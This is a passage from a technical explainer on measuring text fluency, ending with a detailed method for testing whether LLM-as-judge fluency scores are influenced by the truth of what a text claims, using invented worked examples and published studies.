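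Perplexities from different models aren't comparable when the models divide text into different pieces, called tokens. Suppose two models both assign a word a probability of 1/16. The first treats the word as one token, so its perplexity on that word is 16. The second splits it into four tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2.

Perplexity can mislead when models split text into different numbers of tokens, as Arabov and Khaybullina's results show. GPT-2 medium splits the average Bashkir word into 7.8 tokens and YandexGPT into 3.8. On human-written Bashkir, GPT-2 medium had the better perplexity, at 2.33 against YandexGPT's 3.29. But YandexGPT did better on bits per byte, which divides by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens, at 0.462 against 0.784 (lower is better on both measures). Native speakers also gave YandexGPT's own writing the highest scores of the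 six models and GPT-2 medium's the lowest. Anyone who uses perplexity to compare texts should therefore score them all with the same model.

The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, corrects for rare words and sentence length:

SLOR(S) = (ln p(S) − ln u(S)) / n

Here u(S) is the product of the words' individual frequencies, ignoring their order. A higher SLOR means the sentence is more likely than its words alone would suggest. The table uses invented probabilities to show the effect.

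| Sentence | ln p(S) | ln u(S) | Perplexity | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boat stopped in Vienna. | −17 | −34 | 30 | 3.40 |
| The boat stopped in Vukovar. | −21 | −38 | 67 | 3.40 |
| The Danube reaches the Black Sea. | −16 | −45 | 14 | 4.83 |
| The Danube reaches the Baltic Sea. | −20 | −48 | 28 | 4.67 |

"Vukovar", the name of a Croatian town, is a much rarer word than "Vienna", so it more than doubles the perplexity of the first sentence. SLOR removes the difference because the word's rarity affects both terms of its formula equally.

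The correction works less well for the false claim. SLOR corrects for "Baltic" being rarer than "Black", but not for "Baltic" being unlikely after "The Danube reaches the". With other probabilities, SLOR could even score the false sentence higher than the true one. Subtracting word frequency therefore can't separate bad grammar from an unlikely claim.

### Classifiers and minimal pairs

An acceptability classifier learns from sentences that linguists have marked as acceptable or unacceptable. It should handle the Danube sentences better than perplexity does, because its training labels depend on whether a sentence is possible English, not on whether it is true. But meaning can still affect those labels. Many linguists would reject "The rock persuaded Anna to leave" for its odd meaning, although its grammar is perfect. A classifier trained on such examples may mark down other strange claims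 too.

These classifiers also capture only part of form. Most of their training sentences are short and contain one clear fault, but a chatbot's answer may sound translated without having any clear fault. A yes-or-no label can't distinguish a good sentence from an adequate one.

Minimal pairs control content more tightly. A linguist writes two sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The results were clear" and "The results was clear". The researcher then checks whether a model gives the correct one a higher probability. Both sentences make the same claim and share any rare words, so the effects of these on probability largely cancel. The score is the share of pairs the model gets right.

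This measures a model's knowledge of grammar, not the quality of the text it writes. It could show whether steering has damaged a model's command of verb agreement, for example, but a model can prefer the correct sentence in every pair and still write stilted answers. It also covers only the kinds of error its designers thought to include.

### Counting errors and repeated phrases

Another approach is to correct a text and count the changes. "The Danube flow into Baltic Sea" needs two corrections in six words, "flows" and "the", which is a rate of 33 per 100 words. The count is easy to explain, and a reader can check every correction.

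The correction rate also reflects content if the corrector fixes facts. Someone who changes "Baltic" to "Black" makes three corrections, and the rate rises to 50 per 100 words. A language model used as the corrector might fix facts unasked or polish sentences that are already correct. Counting only certain types of correction, such as agreement and spelling, reduces both problems but misses most translated phrasing.

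Error counts also need an agreed standard. Limkonchotiwat and colleagues explain that Thai dialects have no standard spelling, so one word may have several correct forms. Their human graders accepted any spelling with the right pronunciation, which an ordinary spell checker can't do.

The researchers also used ROUGE-L in the same study, which measures how many words a text shares with a reference answer in the same order. It failed to grade form because it mostly rewarded content. Llama 3.1 70B scored 67 on questions in the southern dialect Dambro, higher than its 56 in standard Thai, even though it didn't answer in Dambro. The reference answers shared so many words with standard Thai that a correct answer in the wrong dialect could still score well.

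Some papers on model editing, which changes a single fact stored in a model, use the word "fluency" for a measure of repetition. They count the n-grams in a text, which are sequences of n neighbouring words, and calculate the entropy

H = −Σ f(g) log₂ f(g)

where f(g) is the share of the text's n-grams that are g. The usual version combines the values for two-word and three-word sequences. The examples below use two-word sequences only.

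| Text | Different two-word sequences | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The Danube reaches the Black Sea in Romania | 7 of 7 | 2.81 |
| The Danube reaches the Baltic Sea in Romania | 7 of 7 | 2.81 |
| Sea the in Danube Romania reaches Black the | 7 of 7 | 2.81 |
| the sea the sea the sea the sea | 2 of 7 | 0.99 |

The true and false sentences get the same entropy score, so truth does not affect this measure here. That suits model editing, where the researcher may have made the model state a falsehood on purpose. But the scrambled sentence also gets the same score. Entropy detects repetition, which is a common sign of damage to a model, and almost nothing else about fluency. It also tends to rise with text length, so comparisons need texts of similar length.

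### Could Bashkir have its own scorer?

Researchers could probably build a scorer like the Norwegian one for Bashkir, at least in part. Arabov and Khaybullina mention a collection of 9.7 million matching Russian and Bashkir sentences and several translation systems for the two languages. Back-translation could therefore go through Russian, which would train the scorer to detect phrasing copied from Russian. Some of the collection is machine-translated, so the researchers would have to take the "better" sentences from elsewhere. Arabov and Khaybullina's own collection of Bashkir web texts could supply them, although 59% of its documents come from Wikipedia, which would bias the sentences towards a formal style.

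Finding a model to build the scorer on is harder. NorMistral already wrote good Norwegian, but native speakers gave the best Bashkir model in the study only 2.94 out of 5 for grammar. A scorer built on that model might miss many of the errors that the general judges missed. Corrected learner essays would help with grammar, but people who know the language well would have to correct them.

Native speakers would still have to check the scorer, and they should compare answers from the same model as well as from different models. Otherwise, a scorer that only detects which model wrote a text could pass the check.

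## How can a fluency judge be tested for the influence of content?

A researcher can test a fluency judge by giving it four versions of a text that combine good and bad wording with true and false claims, as in the Danube example at the start. A judge that grades wording alone will lower its score for clumsy wording and leave it unchanged for a false claim. The test works for both a prompted judge model and a trained scorer like the Norwegian one. Hu and colleagues damaged good texts in only one way at a time, so their results can't show how a false claim affects the score of a text that is already clumsy.

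### Preparing and scoring the texts

1. **Write the base texts.** Collect 100 or more short, true, well-written texts of the kind the judge will grade.
2. **Make two edits to each.** One edit replaces a fact with a falsehood, and the other adds language errors. Each edit alone gives one new version, and both together give the last. The two false versions then share a falsehood, and the two clumsy versions share their errors.
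3. **Check the edits with people.** Readers who don't know which version is the original confirm that the falsehood changed only the truth of the text and that the language errors changed only its wording.
4. **Score every version separately.** Shuffle all the versions and use a new call for each, so that the judge can't compare them.
5. **Repeat some of the calls.** Scores vary between runs even when nothing else changes. When Kochelka and colleagues ran the same faithfulness prompt twice, 8.9% of Kimi's scores and 11.1% of DeepSeek's changed.

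A false name may also be longer or rarer than the true one. Swapping names between paired items solves this. For example, the Danube flows into the Black Sea and the Oder into the Baltic, so swapping the seas makes both statements false. Every name then appears equally often in true and false texts.

The judge should also score all four versions for accuracy, with a separate prompt. An error the judge doesn't detect can't affect its fluency score, so a steady fluency score is little evidence that it separates form from content unless the falsehood lowers the accuracy score.

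### Calculating the leakage

The averages below are invented. They stand for a judge's fluency scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | True | False | Drop for falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good form | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Bad form | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Drop for bad form | 2.4 | 2.0 | |

Three numbers summarise the table:

- The form effect is the average drop for bad form, (2.4 + 2.0) / 2 = 2.2.
- The content effect is the average drop for falsehood, (0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4.
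- The interaction is the difference between the two drops for falsehood, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

The content effect is 0.4 / 2.2, or 0.18, of the form effect. To turn this into the leakage λ, recall the earlier model, S = (1 − λ)F + λC. If both edits lower their own quality by the same amount d, the form effect is (1 − λ)d and the content effect is λd. Then

λ = 0.4 / (2.2 + 0.4) ≈ 0.15

That is just under 0.167, the leakage at which the earlier ranking reversed. The more fluent system would still score higher, but its reported lead would be about 0.02 points instead of 0.3.

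The interaction makes even that result doubtful, because λ is constant in the model, whereas this judge penalises falsehood three times as much in good prose as in bad. Both systems in the ranking example wrote well, so the relevant comparisons are in the top row and the first column. Starting from the fluent true text, falsehood lowers the score by 0.6 and bad form lowers it by 2.4. This gives λ = 0.6 / 3.0 = 0.20, a value at which the wrong system ranks higher.

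Equal severity is a big assumption, since nobody can say how many spelling mistakes equal one wrong date. If the false edits lower content by d_C and the clumsy edits lower form by d_F, then

λ / (1 − λ) = 0.18 × d_F / d_C

λ falls to about 0.08 if the falsehoods are twice as severe as the language errors, and rises to about 0.27 if they are half as severe. Taking both kinds of error from the systems under comparison at least keeps the edits realistic.

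A researcher can also avoid λ and work in points. Suppose two systems both write fluently, but one makes a false claim in 40% of its answers and the other in 10%. If the judge takes 0.6 points off the fluency score for each false answer, this leakage alone puts the first system 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 points behind on average. Judge error would then account for almost all of a reported fluency gap of 0.2.

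A researcher can test a pairwise judge by counting how often it picks a true version over an equally fluent false one, and how often it picks a clumsy true version over a fluent false one. Each pair needs to appear in both orders, because the order can change the verdict. In *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), a small judge model gave consistent verdicts in both orders for only 48% of Swahili pairs.

### How many texts?

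Four versions each of 100 texts give 400 scores, but the scores aren't independent, because versions of the same text share a topic and most of their words. To account for this with a bootstrap, the researcher draws 100 texts at random, allowing repeats and keeping each text's four versions together, and recalculates the effects. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Kochelka and colleagues kept sentences from the same data together in this way, and Chen and colleagues did the same with edits of the same base sentence.

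Suppose the content effect varies between items with a standard deviation of 1 point. With 100 items, the standard error of the mean effect is 0.1, so the interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.6. If the form effect is held at 2.2, λ lies between 0.08 and 0.21. This is enough to show that content influences the judge's fluency scores, but it doesn't rule out that the influence changes the ranking.

Proving that λ is below 0.167 would take far more texts. The content effect at that threshold is 0.44, only 0.04 above the measured value, and an interval narrow enough to separate the two needs about 2,400 items. Anyone with results this close to the threshold would do better to find a judge with less leakage.

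### A judge that never changes its score

The test must measure the form effect as well as the content effect, because a judge that gives every text the same score has no leakage but is useless. Both effects are zero for that judge, so λ is 0 / 0, which is undefined.

Averaging a judge's success rates on harmless edits and on edits that should change its verdict would give 50% both to a judge that never changes its verdict and to one that always does. Chen and colleagues therefore report the two rates side by side and treat a judge as uninterpretable if its verdicts change too often after harmless edits.

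Another way to detect an unresponsive judge is to change the criterion and keep the text the same. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the grading criterion for 1,000 health conversations, which should have reversed every verdict. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of the failures may come from bad rewrites, although the researchers checked the criteria by hand. Still, the rates are low enough to suggest that the criterion often had little effect on the judges' verdicts.

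The accuracy scores for the four versions allow a similar check without reversed criteria. Under the accuracy prompt, the content effect should be large and the form effect close to zero. If the fluency and accuracy prompts produce the same pattern of scores, the judge is grading general quality in both cases.

### Agreement with people

A fluency judge can agree well with human raters overall even when content strongly influences its scores, because most test sets contain few false texts. Suppose a judge matches people's fluency scores exactly on 90 true texts and scores 10 false ones a full point too low. It agrees with people on 90% of the texts, and its average error is only 0.1 points. Reporting the two groups separately shows 100% agreement on the true texts and 0% on the false ones.

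Kochelka and colleagues warn about this kind of bias after comparing judges with human ratings. Kimi's fluency scores averaged 0.50 points below the human ones. That figure would be the same if Kimi were half a point too strict with every sentence or a full point too strict with half of them. Calculating the gap separately for true and false sentences would show whether Kimi was stricter with one group. When they split the faithfulness gap this way, they found the bias towards factual data described earlier.

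A judge can also agree closely with human labels by measuring a different quality that predicts them. Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that used only surface features such as length and punctuation. These matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot answers, where guessing would match 50%. Similarly, if the fluent systems in a fluency test are also the accurate ones, a judge that graded accuracy alone would agree fairly well with people's fluency scores.

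### Partial correlation

Sometimes a researcher has only existing texts and scores and can't make new versions. Partial correlation is the usual fallback. It estimates how closely two scores x and y are related after removing what each shares with a third score z:

r(xy·z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, applied it to 130 recordings of people learning English. A formula based mostly on timing, such as the length of pauses and the number of words between them, scored each recording. About 80 trained raters had scored the same recordings on ten criteria and overall.

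| Human criterion | Correlation with the formula | After controlling for the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.765 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy | 0.744 | 0.27 |
| Logicality | 0.686 | −0.17 |
| Sophistication | 0.682 | −0.30 |

The raw correlations are nearly equal, because speakers who do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others. The partial correlations separate the criteria much more clearly, and Uehara concludes that the formula measures delivery rather than general ability.

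The order of the criteria supports that conclusion, but the negative partial correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. An overall score is probably close to an average of the separate criteria. Subtracting it from each criterion therefore leaves remainders that roughly sum to zero, so some partial correlations will almost inevitably be negative.

For a fluency judge, x would be the judge's fluency score, y a human accuracy score and z a human fluency score. A positive partial correlation would suggest leakage, but noise in the human fluency scores can also produce one. Suppose a judge has no leakage, its scores correlate at 0.9 with true fluency, and true fluency correlates at 0.5 with accuracy. The judge's scores will then correlate at 0.45 with accuracy. Controlling for true fluency would reduce that correlation to zero. Controlling for one person's fluency scores would leave about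 0.36 if that person's reliability is 0.37, which is Uehara's estimate for a single trained rater (1 means no noise).

The method can also miss leakage. If false claims lower the human fluency scores too, controlling for those scores removes the part of the leakage that the judge shares with people. Partial correlation is therefore useful for deciding which judges to test properly, but it can't replace the four versions.

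### Existing test suites

Researchers can borrow edits from several existing collections of deliberately damaged texts. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) presents an early one, with 34 templates covering 18 criteria. Each template aims to damage one quality, for example by changing "Cameron is the director of Titanic" to "Kate is the director of Titanic". People then judged how much each edit should change a score. The paper predates judge models and tests 25 automatic metrics, most of which give a text a single score, with no separate score for fluency.

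Newer suites test judge models, but mostly on overall quality or correctness. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) present software from the RAND Corporation that rewrites a response so that the correct verdict changes. It also reformats, paraphrases, lengthens or shortens responses in ways that should not change their scores. None of the four judges they tested was reliable on all four benchmarks, and changes of layout often reduced reliability more than changes of wording did.

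Most of those tests used only ten texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, gave the expected score to four of ten paraphrased student essays, a rate with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%. Tests this small can reveal a seriously flawed judge, but they can't measure a small influence of content on its fluency scores.

BabelJudge damages responses in five ways, at two levels of severity: it cuts off the end, shuffles sentences, alters numbers, deletes names or repeats sentences. The correct choice is always the original, so nobody has to label the pairs. Only altering numbers reliably changes content while leaving the wording intact, and the suite has no edit for grammar or spelling. Another stated limitation of KC is that it doesn't cover subtle factual errors or fluent inventions, which a fluency test most needs to include.

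These suites and *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) vary form and content separately. The paper measures a judge's preference for an answer with a bullet point in one set of comparisons and its choice of true over false answers in another. The bullet-point comparisons always present the answers in the same order, so a preference for one position could look like a preference for a style.

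Two other designs come closer to a crossed test. Zhou and colleagues paired correct English answers with incorrect ones in another language, and vice versa, while controlling for perplexity. RM-Bench, a benchmark for the models that score answers during training, presents each pair of answers at three levels of style. Chen and colleagues found that predictors using only surface features scored 54.7% on it, little better than chance, which is a good reason to copy its design. But neither design combines good and bad grammar with true and false claims and then asks for a fluency score.

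### Edits that change too much

Edits often change more than the researcher intended, and edits that should be harmless can be the hardest to get right. Chen and colleagues had three people check 190 edits that should have left the strength of a scientific claim unchanged, and only 96 passed. One problem was that padding such as "as is well known" adds a new assertion. In an early batch of 46 edits designed to change only length, most annotators thought the claim had changed in 67.4% of the edits.

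Rewriting the editing model's instructions three times didn't solve this. An automatic check for a fixed list of phrases did, and the rate fell to 10.9% in a new batch. Researchers could use a similar check to confirm that clumsy versions keep every name, number and negation from the original.

False versions have the opposite problem, because a falsehood can damage the wording. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to make correct answers progressively more false while keeping them fluent. In their printed example, the mildest version moves the adoption of the Declaration of Independence to August 5 but leaves the holiday on the Fourth of July and the vote "two days earlier" on July 2. A careful reader will stop at that contradiction. The most extreme version also contains the phrase "the United States of the Colonies", which is bad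 English.

Such edits are acceptable in a test of factual accuracy, which is what Gharsallah and colleagues needed. In a fluency test, they would make a judge that ignores content appear to be influenced by it. Every mention of a changed fact has to change too, which is much easier in short texts.

The people who check the edits may also confuse form with content. Seeing the versions side by side and having a detailed definition of fluency helped Hu and colleagues' annotators separate the two. Chen and colleagues also set a minimum agreement of 0.75 in advance and dropped any type of edit that fell below it. Researchers should publish how many edits they reject, since a test that keeps only the clearest edits may not represent ordinary text.

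### Subtle and blatant falsehoods

A judge may ignore a wrong date in a long answer but take two points off an answer in which every sentence is false. Averaging the effect of content across such cases can hide this difference, so the test should include several levels of falsehood, with separate results for each.

Gharsallah and colleagues' design, which used one correct answer and four increasingly false ones for each of 100 questions, is a good model. Judges scored the answers for accuracy with the correct answer in view. The correlation between the level of falsehood and the score ranged from −0.62 to −0.74, where −1 would mean that scores fell in perfect proportion to the level. A method that split answers into single claims and checked each one reached −0.87. Judges thus follow the severity of errors only roughly, even when they are grading accuracy.

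Ideally, the accuracy score falls with each level of falsehood while the fluency score stays the same. If neither score changes, the falsehoods were too subtle for the judge to detect. The items should include both famous and obscure facts, because a judge without a source can detect only errors about facts it learned in training.

### After a model update

A test result applies only to the model, prompt and rating scale used in the test. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* that changing the rating scale alone shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points when judges rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. They also found that switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points in a separate task, where judges marked answers right or wrong.

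New versions of the same model can also score differently. The essay audit *LLM Judges as Raters* compared five pairs of older and newer models, and average scores shifted in all five, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect the four larger shifts, but the smallest, 19 points, needed about 100.

Rescoring a fixed set of texts is an easy way to detect changes in strictness, but the average score can miss a change in leakage. Suppose an update to the judge changes the four invented averages from 4.8, 4.2, 2.4 and 2.2 to 5.0, 4.0, 2.6 and 2.0. The overall average is still 3.4 and the form effect is still 2.2, but the content effect has doubled to 0.8 and λ has risen from 0.15 to 0.27. If an update instead lowers every score by half a point, the judge has become stricter without leaking any more. Detecting a change in leakage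 requires scoring all four versions again.

A researcher can use the same texts to test whether instructing the judge to ignore content works. The judge scores the texts with and without the instruction, using several wordings of each prompt, and the researcher compares the content effects. A smaller content effect counts as an improvement only if the form effect hasn't shrunk too.
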